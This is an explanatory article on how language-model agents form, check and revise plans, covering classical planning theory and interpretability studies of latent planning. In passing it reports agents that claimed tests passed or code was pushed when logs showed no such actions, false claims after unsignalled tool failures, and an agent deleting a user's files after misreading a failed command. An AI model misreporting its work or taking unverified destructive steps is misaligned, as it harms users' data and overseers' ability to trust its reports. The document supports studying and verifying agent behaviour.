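# Plans in language-model agents: how they are formed, checked, revised and stopped, and why a plan is not a record of what happened

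## What a plan is in an agent, and what else keeps track of the work

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text for the next choice. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it can act only if the software around it offers tools, which are commands for editing files, running programs, searching the web or changing a database. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes people delegating software engineering, office work, business operations and scientific research to them, in some cases for several days at a stretch.

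During a long task, an agent often writes a plan, which is text or structured data that states the steps it intends to take. At the end it writes a report of what it did. The same model produces both, and either can be wrong about what happened. Finding out requires checking both the log of the commands that ran and the files or databases themselves.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends everything to the model as one text. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the earlier text and sends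 the longer text back to the model. A single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool. Bolin writes that the work is then complete "from the agent's perspective". This stopping rule does not include checking the files.

The text a model receives in each round is its context, and the maximum length of that text is the model's context window. Codex sends the whole conversation each time, so a plan from an hour ago and the output of a command from a minute ago both reach the model as passages in one long text. When the text grows too long, the harness compacts it, replacing it with something shorter. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses a summary, and detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. After compaction, the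 model may be working from a summary of its earlier actions instead of the original results. Claude Code also writes each message, tool use and result to a session file on disk, so a fuller record exists outside the context.

### The forms a plan takes

The least formal plan is the reasoning that a model generates before it acts. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) enlarges the agent's set of actions A, such as searching an encyclopedia or opening a drawer, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, and calls an element of L a thought. A thought can break a task into steps or adjust an earlier plan. It changes the context for later choices, but it does not affect the environment and returns no observation. For example, writing "now I create the folder" is a thought and does not create the folder.

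Users do not always see such reasoning. Codex, for example, receives it from the model as a short summary with encrypted content attached. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a recent shift in which reasoning models do part of the search for a course of action internally, while external software keeps the task's state and controls permissions.

Other plans are meant to be read. An agent may tell the user in a sentence or two what it will do next, or it may keep a task list. Codex has a built-in tool for updating a plan. In Claude Code, each item on the list is pending, in progress or completed, and Anthropic's *Todo tracking* explains that Claude marks an item completed when the task finishes successfully. The completed status therefore records the model's judgement, and a progress display built from these tool calls shows the same judgement. Anthropic now supplies the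 list tools by default only to older models, because newer ones get through multi-step work without a written list. The Task tools described in *Todo tracking* also have fields for which items block which others, and when filled in, these make the list a graph of dependent steps.

A plan can also be a document for a person to approve. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes Claude Code's plan mode, in which the agent reads files, explores and writes a proposal. The user can approve the proposal, edit it or ask for changes, and in most configurations the harness blocks edits to the source code until the user approves. Anthropic's *Plan mode* gives a sample plan for a page where customers look up insurance claims. The plan lists the files that will change, the order of work, a risk (another system accepts only 50 requests per second) and the proof required at the end, which is a test of the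 four claim states and a matching screenshot.

One agent may produce several of these at once, and they may disagree. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied recorded sessions of developers with coding agents. In the 535 sessions that contained both a task list and a prose plan, the overlap between the two had an average F1 score of 0.275, where 1 is full agreement. The task list usually came early and followed the user's request, while the prose plan came after the agent had read some code and covered only the next few steps. Some of the disagreement may come from extraction errors, because a language model extracted the steps from the prose and, in a hand check, about a fifth of the extracted steps were not in the text.

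Researchers who want to check plans mechanically need a stricter definition. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions from the agent's tool set, each associated with the state that precedes it. Everyday plans mostly leave those states out. For example, "Copy the files into the new folder" does not mention that the folder must exist. A condition like this, which must be true for an action to be possible, is called a precondition.

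### One action at a time, or a plan first

ReAct is also the name of the most common agent design, in which thought, action and observation alternate and the agent chooses each action with the latest result in its context. Yao and colleagues compared this with reasoning alone on questions that require several facts, and labelled samples of successes and failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone, and a frequent one was a loop in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions. The model was Google's PaLM, from 2022, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Later guides still describe the same weakness, noting that an agent that looks only one step ahead can wander from its task.

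The main alternative is plan-then-execute, which *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) divides into a planner and an executor. The planner, usually a strong model, writes the complete plan as a numbered list, structured data or a graph. The executor turns each step into actions, and can be a smaller model or a simple program. In some systems, a person or a second program inspects the plan before execution starts. Planning in advance makes the agent more predictable and saves calls to the expensive model. But if an early step fails, the rest of the plan may no longer make sense, and a system that can't replan will carry on regardless. Many designs therefore mix the two approaches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends ReAct for unknown environments and plan-then-execute for well-defined tasks, and describes a hybrid with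 a high-level plan and a ReAct loop inside each step.

*As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse agents do when they act without seeing the latest result. It compared agents that choose one action at a time with agents that write up to five actions in a single call to the model. In a batch, the model writes the fourth action before the results of the first three exist. Across two text-based benchmarks and one with images, batching cut the weighted token cost to between 38% and 57% of the step-by-step cost, but average scores fell by 5 to 10 points out of 100. Zhu and colleagues then had the model write down the outcome it expected from each action. The system compared this with the actual observation and discarded the rest of the batch if the two did not match. Scores returned to within one point of the step-by-step agents' scores, at 65% to 71% of their cost.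 Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from continuing the batch after an action had an unexpected result.

### Four records that can disagree

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich separate three records that a session leaves behind. The agent writes the plan before acting and the self-report, usually its last message, afterwards. The harness writes the execution log, the list of tool calls and their results, as the calls happen. A fourth item belongs beside them: the environment state, meaning how the files, databases or physical objects actually stand. Xu and colleagues keep it apart in their notation, where an assessment at time t is

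S_t = V(T, E_0, τ_0:t, E_t, O_t).

Here T is the task, E_0 the state at the start, τ the sequence of actions and feedback, E_t the state now and O_t the outcome so far. The log (τ) and the state (E_t) are separate inputs because neither can replace the other.

An agent's plan shows what it proposed to do and its self-report shows what it claimed to have done, but neither proves that it did the work. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. In another, the agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote copy of the code, but the log contained no push.

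The log is much stronger evidence, because the model does not write the results in it. It proves that a call was made and what the call returned. Ticking an item on a task list is also logged as a call, but that entry proves only that the model marked the item completed, not that the work was done.

A tool's response may also not show the full effect of the call. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs (interfaces that programs use to query a database). Eleven of them returned a success code with a wrong or incomplete answer for at least one plausible mistake in the request. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the whole collection, which in the worst case was 691 times too large. Nothing in such a response shows that it is wrong, so finding the error takes further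 queries. The study tested only requests for information, not commands that change something, though it lists ignored updates among the failures to check for.

Agents often miss failures that the tool doesn't report. In the 1,920 trials of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error, but 58.8% of the time when it returned a well-formed wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where there were none, so 58.8% overstates real detection. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found compatible results. Its agents reported failures honestly when the tool's response signalled them, and most of their false claims followed failures that nothing had signalled. An error missing from the log is therefore likely to be missing from the agent's self-report too.

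Inspecting the environment settles what is true now, but it reveals less about what happened earlier. An empty folder does not show who emptied it or when, and other people and programs may have changed things while the agent worked.

### An example: moving a firm's files

Suppose an agent must move a firm's 300 client files. Its plan has five steps: create a new folder, copy the files into it, compare the counts, delete the originals, and report back. The storage system returns a success code for the first step but doesn't create the folder, so the agent marks the step as done.

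The agent then copies the files. If the destination folder does not exist, many copy commands create a single file with that name. Each copy then overwrites the previous one, so after 300 success messages there is one file where the folder should be. If the agent lists the destination in step 3, it finds one file instead of 300 and can stop before deleting the originals. If it only counts the success messages in its context, it gets the expected 300 and deletes the originals.

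According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, the product manager Anuraag Gupta reported on 21 July 2025 that Google's command-line agent had permanently deleted his files after it misread a failed attempt to create a directory. The Windows move command renames a file when the destination does not exist. According to the same page, each file therefore took the same name and overwrote the one before, until only the last was left.

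Xu and colleagues distinguish four grades of effect that help locate the error. An action is attempted once the agent issues it and accepted once the interface acknowledges it. An effect is committed when the target state reflects it, and verified when someone has also checked it against the relevant requirement. The grades apply to the worse version of the example as follows.

| Step | Task list | Execution log | Environment state | Grade reached |
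|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the folder | ticked | one call, success returned | no folder | accepted |
| 2. Copy 300 files | ticked | 300 calls, 300 successes returned | one file under the folder's name | accepted |
| 3. Compare the counts | ticked | no call that lists the destination | unchanged | none |
| 4. Delete the originals | ticked | 300 calls, 300 successes returned | originals gone | committed |

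The agent then reports that it has moved all 300 files. Only the destructive step has had its full intended effect. That step would even count as verified if the check required only that the old folder be empty, so a grade means little unless the reader knows which requirement the check used.

The grades also matter when an operation's effect is uncertain. Xu and colleagues treat such an operation as pending until the agent has inspected the state, and only then should the agent keep, repair or retry it. Retrying may send a message twice, though it does little harm if the operation only creates a folder.

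### Authority over the next step and authority about the past

The plan is still useful. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of developers who review coding agents' plans, describes a plan as changing when the developer accepts it, from the agent's forecast of what it intends to do into a record of what the developer allowed. In the study, these records often contained more than the original request.

An accepted plan sets what should happen next, but systems differ in how strictly they enforce it. A harness can block edits until a person has approved the plan, and an executor can take its next step directly from the plan's list of steps. In a ReAct loop, the plan is only text in the context, and the model may or may not follow it.

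A plan is good evidence only of which steps the agent proposed and, where the system logs it, who accepted them. It does not show whether the agent carried them out. *Waypoint* therefore calls for completion records that link to the accepted plan, give evidence of execution, and separate the agent's own account from an independent check.

In the file-moving example, the plan puts deletion after the comparison of counts. If the firm and the agent later disagree about whether a command ran, the log is the authoritative record. The storage system itself is the authoritative source on whether the copies exist. Before step 4, the agent therefore needs both a plan that allows the deletion and a fresh listing that shows 300 files in the destination.

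## Theory: what a valid plan guarantees and what it leaves open

A plan is valid if it would reach its goal were the world as its author assumed. Planning researchers have used a precise version of this definition since about 1970, and it explains how an agent can have a valid plan and still fail at the task.

### Planning tasks and valid plans

A planning task has five parts:

- a set of states S, each a description of how things might stand;
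- a set of actions A;
- a transition function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that results if the agent takes action a in state s (if a is impossible in s, γ(s, a) is undefined);
- a start state s₀;
- a goal G, meaning the facts that must be true at the end.

A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ. From the start state s₀, each action leads to the next state: s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂), and so on. The plan is valid if all of these states are defined and every fact in G is true in the last one.

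Nobody could write out γ for every possible state, so planners describe actions in a more compact way. The usual notation comes from STRIPS, the planning program of Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describe each action by its preconditions, a list of facts that it deletes and a list of facts that it adds. If a state is a set of facts, then

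γ(s, a) = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that s contains every precondition of a.

Facts on neither list stay as they were. The plan for moving a firm's 300 client files looks like this in the same notation:

| Step | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the folder | name is free | new folder exists | name is free |
| 2. Copy the files | originals in old folder; new folder exists | copies in new folder | nothing |
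| 3. Compare the counts | originals in old folder; copies in new folder | match confirmed | nothing |
| 4. Delete the originals | originals in old folder; match confirmed | old folder empty | originals in old folder |
| 5. Report back | copies in new folder; old folder empty | firm informed | nothing |

At the start, the new folder's name is free and the originals are in the old folder. The goal is for the copies to be in the new folder, the old folder to be empty and the firm to have its report. Step 1 is possible because the name is free, and it creates the folder that step 2 needs. Step 2 makes the copies that step 3 needs, and this continues until the last step, after which all three goal facts are true. The plan is therefore valid. If steps 1 and 2 were swapped, it would be invalid, because the agent would be copying into a folder that did not exist yet.

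According to the table, copying always puts all the files in the new folder, so the comparison in step 3 can only confirm a match. If step 4 did not list "match confirmed" as a precondition, a four-step plan without the comparison would also be valid, and a planner that looks for the shortest plan would choose it. A check is only useful if the description of an earlier step might be wrong. This basic notation can't express that possibility, so whoever writes the action descriptions has to require the check explicitly.

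### What the guarantee assumes

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, states that the remaining steps of a plan are guaranteed to complete the task if the facts they rely on are true in the robot's environment and the actions have the effects described. Either condition can fail when an agent moves files.

The start state may be wrong, for example because a file with the new folder's name already exists. The action model may also be wrong. In the table, copying requires the folder, but a real copy command may run without it. Even with a correct model, an execution can fail, as when the storage system does not create the folder. The guarantee also depends on only the agent changing anything, so it fails if a colleague adds a file to the old folder after the comparison.

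The plan remains valid in all of these cases, because validity depends only on the plan and a description of the world. A program can prove that the plan is valid before anyone has acted, so the proof is not evidence about where the files are.

A plan can also fail often even if each step rarely does. If each of the five steps works as described 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all five work is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. For 14 steps the chance is just under half, and for 50 steps it is about 8%. Real failures are often not independent, since one missing folder makes every copy fail. Without the independence assumption, the chance that all five steps work is between 75%, if no two ever fail in the same run, and 95%, if they always fail together.

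Checking after each step improves these odds. If the agent notices every failure and can retry the step once, each step works 99.75% of the time and all five work in about 98.8% of runs. If it notices only half of the failures, all five work in about 88% of runs. Both figures assume that a failed attempt does no harm, which is reasonable for creating a folder but not for deleting files.

### How Shakey chose its next step

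Shakey was a wheeled vehicle with a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes from room to room. The program STRIPS generated Shakey's plans, and a second program, PLANEX, carried them out. Fikes and colleagues expected actions to miss their intended effects and sensors to return inaccurate data, so they wanted PLANEX to skip steps that had become unnecessary and repeat any that had failed.

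A simple executor uses a counter to run a plan's steps in order. PLANEX instead used a triangle table, which has a row and a column for each step. A step's column lists the facts that the step adds and, further down, which of them are still true after each later step. The leftmost column lists the facts from the start state that the plan relies on. Each step's row therefore shows which facts the step depends on and whether each one comes from an earlier step or was true from the start.

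From this table PLANEX could read off a kernel for each step, which is the set of facts that must be true now for the rest of the plan to work from that step onward. Fikes computes the kernels backwards from the goal. The kernel for the finished plan is G. For any earlier step i,

Kᵢ = preconditions(aᵢ) ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − add(aᵢ)).

In words, the agent needs whatever step i requires, plus whatever the later steps require that step i will not supply. For the file-moving plan, this gives:

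| Continue from | Facts that must be true now |
|---|---|
| Finished | copies in new folder; old folder empty; firm informed |
| 5. Report back | copies in new folder; old folder empty |
| 4. Delete the originals | originals in old folder; copies in new folder; match confirmed |
| 3. Compare the counts | originals in old folder; copies in new folder |
| 2. Copy the files | originals in old folder; new folder exists |
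| 1. Create the folder | originals in old folder; name is free |

Before every action, PLANEX looked for a true kernel, working backwards from the end of the plan. If the goal was already true, it stopped. Otherwise, it took the step belonging to the first true kernel it found. If it found none, it called STRIPS for a new plan.

Suppose the storage system reports success for step 1 but creates no folder. An executor with a step counter starts copying, while an executor with a triangle table finds that the kernel for step 2 is false and the kernel for step 1 is true, so it tries again to create the folder. If a colleague has already copied the files, the executor with the triangle table goes straight to the comparison. If the agent has already run the copy commands without a folder, so that a single file now has the folder's name, no kernel is true and the executor has to replan, but the firm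 has lost nothing because the originals are still there.

Fikes traces an imagined task in which all three responses occur. The robot has to push three boxes together, but its world model has one box in the wrong position, omits another box and lists a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box and repeats the step by a different route. It then finds that two of the three boxes are already side by side, so it skips pushing them together. At the closed door, no kernel is true. STRIPS plans a route through two other doors to a state where the kernel for the original plan's last step is true. PLANEX finishes the task from there.

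PLANEX's weakness was that it tested the kernels against the robot's stored model of the world. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman objects that the program was built on the assumption that carrying out a step meant the robot had really moved. This is a little harsh, since in Fikes's scenario the movement routine detects the collision, takes a picture and corrects the model. Earl Sacerdoti, whom Suchman quotes, describes the problem more accurately. He writes that PLANEX relied on there being an adequate way to keep the model accurate, and that this was almost true for a robot with only a few possible actions.

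Sacerdoti's own system, NOAH, guided a person through a task and asked after each instruction whether the person had done it. If the person said yes, NOAH updated its model on the assumption that they had understood the instruction and carried it out successfully. A language-model agent that updates its picture of the files from success codes has a similar weakness. It could test every kernel correctly and still delete the originals when the copies are not in the new folder, because its context lists "copies in new folder" as true.

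In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) thought the method's rationale was still relevant and proposed an expanded version as a general language for programming robots. A recent blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, reports that the method's backward calculation and its way of generalising plans can still produce policies that beat the state of the art in planning.

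### When to keep a plan and when to reconsider it

PLANEX called the planner again only when it could not continue with the old plan. Fikes and colleagues noted that many execution problems would disappear if the system replanned completely after every action, but they rejected this because it would take too much computing time. Without stored plans to build on, their planner needed 14 minutes for a seven-step problem.

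In the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman gave a more general reason for sticking to plans. An agent with unlimited time could work out the best action afresh at every moment, but real agents take time to deliberate, and the longer they take, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine their assumptions. Committing to a plan leaves the agent less to think about. It focuses the agent on how to carry out the next part of the plan, and it rules out conflicting options before the agent has to weigh them. It also lets other people, and the agent itself later, rely on what the agent will do.

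Bratman describes plans as partial, with the agent filling in details as they become relevant. An agent that has decided to copy files into a folder does not compare storage systems again before each file, but it may still have to decide what to do about a duplicate name. On Bratman's account, a person can intend to do something without being sure of success, but it is irrational to intend it while believing that one will not do it.

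Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined commitment in formal logic in 1990. In their theory, an agent has a persistent goal p if it wants p to become true, believes p is not true yet, and will keep the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. A more flexible version also lets the agent drop the goal once it believes its reason for wanting p no longer holds, for example because the firm has cancelled the move.

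These conditions concern what the agent believes. Suppose an agent believes it has moved all the files because it has counted 300 success messages. Under the first condition, it may drop the goal even if the new folder is empty. The agent has followed the rule correctly but formed its belief on poor evidence. A rule for ending a commitment therefore also needs to specify what evidence the agent must have, such as a fresh listing of the folder.

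In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested different degrees of commitment to a plan in a simplified version of a simulation called Tileworld. Holes appear and disappear on a grid, and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious agent reconsiders after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans they rarely changed. Cautious agents did better in a fast-changing world because they abandoned holes that had disappeared and noticed new ones.

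Ideally, an agent would deliberate only when this would change its plan. It usually can't know that without deliberating, so it needs a signal that is quick to check, such as a false kernel or an unexpected result. Researchers have since expressed this trade-off as a formula for language-model agents. The right policy also depends on how much damage a wrong assumption could do at each step, as well as on how fast the environment changes. A bold policy suits copying files into a folder that nobody else uses, but deleting the originals calls for a cautious one even in such a stable setting, since the agent may not be able to undo it.

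### Do plans control action?

PLANEX and the theories of commitment both treat a plan as something that produces actions. Suchman disputed that human plans do this. At Xerox, she studied people using a photocopier with a computerised help system, whose design assumed that people's actions reflect an underlying plan. She concluded that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". She uses "situated action" to mean action as it depends on its particular circumstances.

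Suchman illustrates the point with two navigators, an example that goes back to the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. The European navigator charts a course in advance and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course. She argues that all action, even planned action, is essentially like the Trukese navigator's. Nobody can fully foresee the circumstances, so plans stay vague, and people use them as a resource for working out what to do.

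She also claims that when people describe afterwards what they did, they tend to present it as following the plan and leave out the improvisation. If an agent builds its final report from the plan, the report can mislead in the same way by suggesting that every step went as intended.

Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, brought a similar view into AI. They contrast plans as programs, which a simple executor runs mechanically, with plans as communications, which an agent interprets as a person interprets directions and uses as one resource among others. They raise four objections to plans as programs: constructing them is computationally intractable, unpredictable events upset them, they need an impractical amount of detail, and something still has to work out which real objects the plan's words refer to.

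Their main example is a walk to a subway station in Boston. The directions fit in one sentence, and three people who didn't know the area all found the station. But the directions didn't mention that one street had no sign where the walkers had to cross it, or that a fence forced a short detour, and the walkers had to realise that a driveway did not count as "the first right". Three people on one short route are not much of a test, but the example does show how much work readers do to make a short plan usable, and the plan's author was relying on them to do it.

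Agre and Chapman also built Pengi, a program that plays a video game without making or following plans. In one situation, the player has to kick an ice cube twice, from different sides, to hit an enemy. A plan executor makes the fourth and last move "because the value of its program counter is four". Pengi makes the same move because it detects that the kick is likely to hit. This contrast is a weaker objection to PLANEX than to a simple executor, because PLANEX also chose its next step based on its model of the current state. Their complaint about missed opportunities is a stronger objection to PLANEX than this contrast is, because PLANEX could take only the shortcuts that its kernels covered.

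Chapman later wrote that plans are not necessary, or necessarily useful, in activity. The same article reports Matthew Ginsberg's objection that systems which store a response for every situation are infeasible because the number of entries grows exponentially. Pengi's designers reported that it regularly did silly things in situations they had not yet prepared it for.

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defend the view that plans control action. Suchman imagines someone who plans a canoe route through rapids but, once in the water, effectively abandons the plan and falls back on skill. Vera and Simon reply that experienced canoeists would find this very strange, and that anyone likely to have to abandon the route should not attempt the rapids. They add that stunt performers attribute 99% of their work to planning. Like Suchman's example, these are anecdotes, and they do not settle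 how often people depart from plans.

Vera and Simon mainly argue that most plans are strategies that determine each action from current information, not fixed sequences of actions. A good plan for the rapids, in their view, includes ways of recovering after the canoe drifts off its route. They also accept that people often act without planning, and that planning without feedback is ineffective.

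Much of the dispute comes from this difference in meaning. Suchman's plan is a description of a course of action, close to the sequence a₁, …, aₙ. Vera and Simon's plan is closer to what planning researchers call a policy, a function π: S → A that gives an action for each state. When the paddler reacts to a current, Suchman sees skill taking over from the plan, while Vera and Simon see a stored strategy, which they count as part of the plan. These descriptions can both be right. *Situated cognition*, a later paper on the debate, agrees that Vera and Simon rebutted many of their opponents' claims, but argues that they overlooked an important reading of the situated arguments. A triangle table has features of both kinds of plan, because it turns a fixed sequence into a partial policy that gives an action in any state where some kernel is true.

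Each side also explains something that the other handles poorly. Suchman, Agre and Chapman explain why a vague plan can work in conditions its author never considered, and why an account written afterwards may look tidier than the events. Vera and Simon explain why preparation makes a difference. In the file-moving example, the plan is what specifies that the agent should compare the two folders before deleting one, since the agent couldn't get that order from a listing of the folders.

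In Agre and Chapman's terms, a plan-then-execute agent treats its plan as a program, while a ReAct agent treats it as a communication. Researchers can now test Suchman's claim by using logs of real coding sessions to measure how often ReAct agents depart from their plans.

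## Studies of model internals: whether a plan exists before it is written

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It might choose each token without planning later ones, or it might first select a later word or action and then choose tokens that lead to it. In the second case, the model has a plan before it writes one down, and the two may differ. Researchers look for unwritten plans in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at each of its layers.

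### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. To test whether a model picks its rhymes in advance, researchers record the activations at the end of a poem's first line and train a probe to predict the last word of the second line. The simplest probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are learned during training, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. If the probe succeeds on new poems, the activations contain information about the later word.

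Even if a probe can predict a model's future tokens from its activations, the model may not use that information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task needs no planning. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations.

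Causal intervention tests for use. Researchers change the activations while the model runs and watch what happens to the output. In activation patching, they replace an activation with one from a run on a different prompt. In steering, they add a direction to it:

h′ = h + αv.

Here v is usually the difference between the average activations in two kinds of cases, such as lines that rhyme with "sing" and lines that rhyme with "light", and α sets the strength of the intervention. If the poem now ends in the new rhyme, the activations at that place affect the rhyme. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the model may also hold the same information elsewhere.

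Hanna and Ameisen count an internal representation as planning only if it causes a later word (forward planning) and also shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" only if "accountant" is coming.

### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers looked for features, patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. When the Anthropic researchers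 suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The comparison leading up to "rabbit" also disappeared, so the experiment showed both forward and backward planning.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model. Anthropic also says its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

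Nainani and colleagues turned the idea into a test for other models. A feature counts as planning if it promotes a particular later token and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, completed the same couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features passed the test. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached the last word, so a successful rhyme is not evidence that the model planned it.

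The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues classified 13 of the 60 short programming tasks it solved as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which takes an extra instruction containing the number 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma before that instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

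Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size in Alibaba's Qwen3 models, tested from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Only the largest model reliably wrote "an" before words like "accountant", and suppressing the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. The results for rhyming couplets were weaker. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, but the words they wrote before the new rhyme fit it no better than the original line's words did.

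Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan implicitly. In one test, they removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the second line. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. This test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's, which required a steered line to suit its new rhyme better than the unsteered line did. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how much preparation counts as planning.

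*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probing and intervention can give very different results. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the best single layer at the line break switched the rhyme in 63% of completions. In the other 13 models, patching every layer at the line break simultaneously switched it in at most 7%.

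Those models relied on the rhyme word in the first line, which was still in their context. Patching that word switched the rhyme in 75% of Llama-3.1-70B's completions, while patching the line break switched it in 2%. Size alone does not explain the difference, since Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did not. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% figure is imprecise (95% interval, 48% to 78%), but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is large.

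### How far ahead the information reaches

The distance depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and on finding routes through a network of points. They measured the mutual information between a summary A of the activations before the model's first output and a summary B of its state at each later token:

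I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

This measure is zero if A gives no information about B, and it rises as A gives more. In the grammar task, it fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In route-finding, it stayed high for later steps. On the shorter routes, the early activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as they would if the model worked backwards from the goal. They also contained information about a second correct route that the model did not write. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so these results do not show that the models used the information.

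In ordinary prose, models seem to plan only a short way ahead. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, took activations from the break between two paragraphs in Llama-3.2-3B and tried to reconstruct the next paragraph. Their better method scored 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph. Text that the model generated from the paragraph's first five tokens alone scored 0.50, and text generated with the full context scored 0.82. When they tried to decode an outline of the whole answer before it began, they usually recovered the general subject but few details. Gemma-2-9B, which they describe as "relatively myopic", showed little sign of the next paragraph's topic until it reached the paragraph break.

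### An agent in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model with public weights, as an agent that had to reach a goal on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. In each round, the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly, and moved up, down, left or right. It chose one of the best possible moves 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference.

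Arghal and colleagues trained probes on activations from just before and just after the reasoning. One probe reconstructed the grid and another predicted the agent's next ten moves. The second probe had to predict all ten at once so that it could not base a guess on its earlier ones. Its score for N moves is the share of cases in which the first N were all correct, and random guessing among four directions would score 0.25ᴺ. The best probe overall had these scores:

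| Opening moves that must all be correct | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | lower | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | lower | 0.006% |

The score for five moves is about 75 times the chance level of 0.25⁵, so the activations contain information about the route. But random guessing is easy to beat, because routes on a grid often continue in the same direction. A probe that detected only the goal's rough location could therefore get several moves right. For example, a probe that predicts the first move correctly 41.5% of the time, and each later move 65% of the time when the earlier ones were correct, would score 0.415 × 0.65⁴, or about 7.4%. The result is compatible with either a worked-out plan or a rough representation of the goal's direction.

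Reasoning made the next move easier to read from the activations and the longer route harder to read. The accuracy of the reconstructed grid also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning leaves the activations with less information about the surroundings and more about the immediate choice. The best probe's estimate of the distance to the goal improved slightly, so the activations did not lose spatial information in general. The model may also have written the longer route into its reasoning, where it could look it up again. The model had usually settled on its move by the end of the reasoning, so a perfect probe should have scored close to 100%, and the actual score of 66.5% partly reflects the probe's limits.

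The reconstructed grids help explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, which is what we would expect if the agent had an imprecise representation of where things were. However, its moves fitted the real grid better overall, so the probe probably introduced some of the imprecision.

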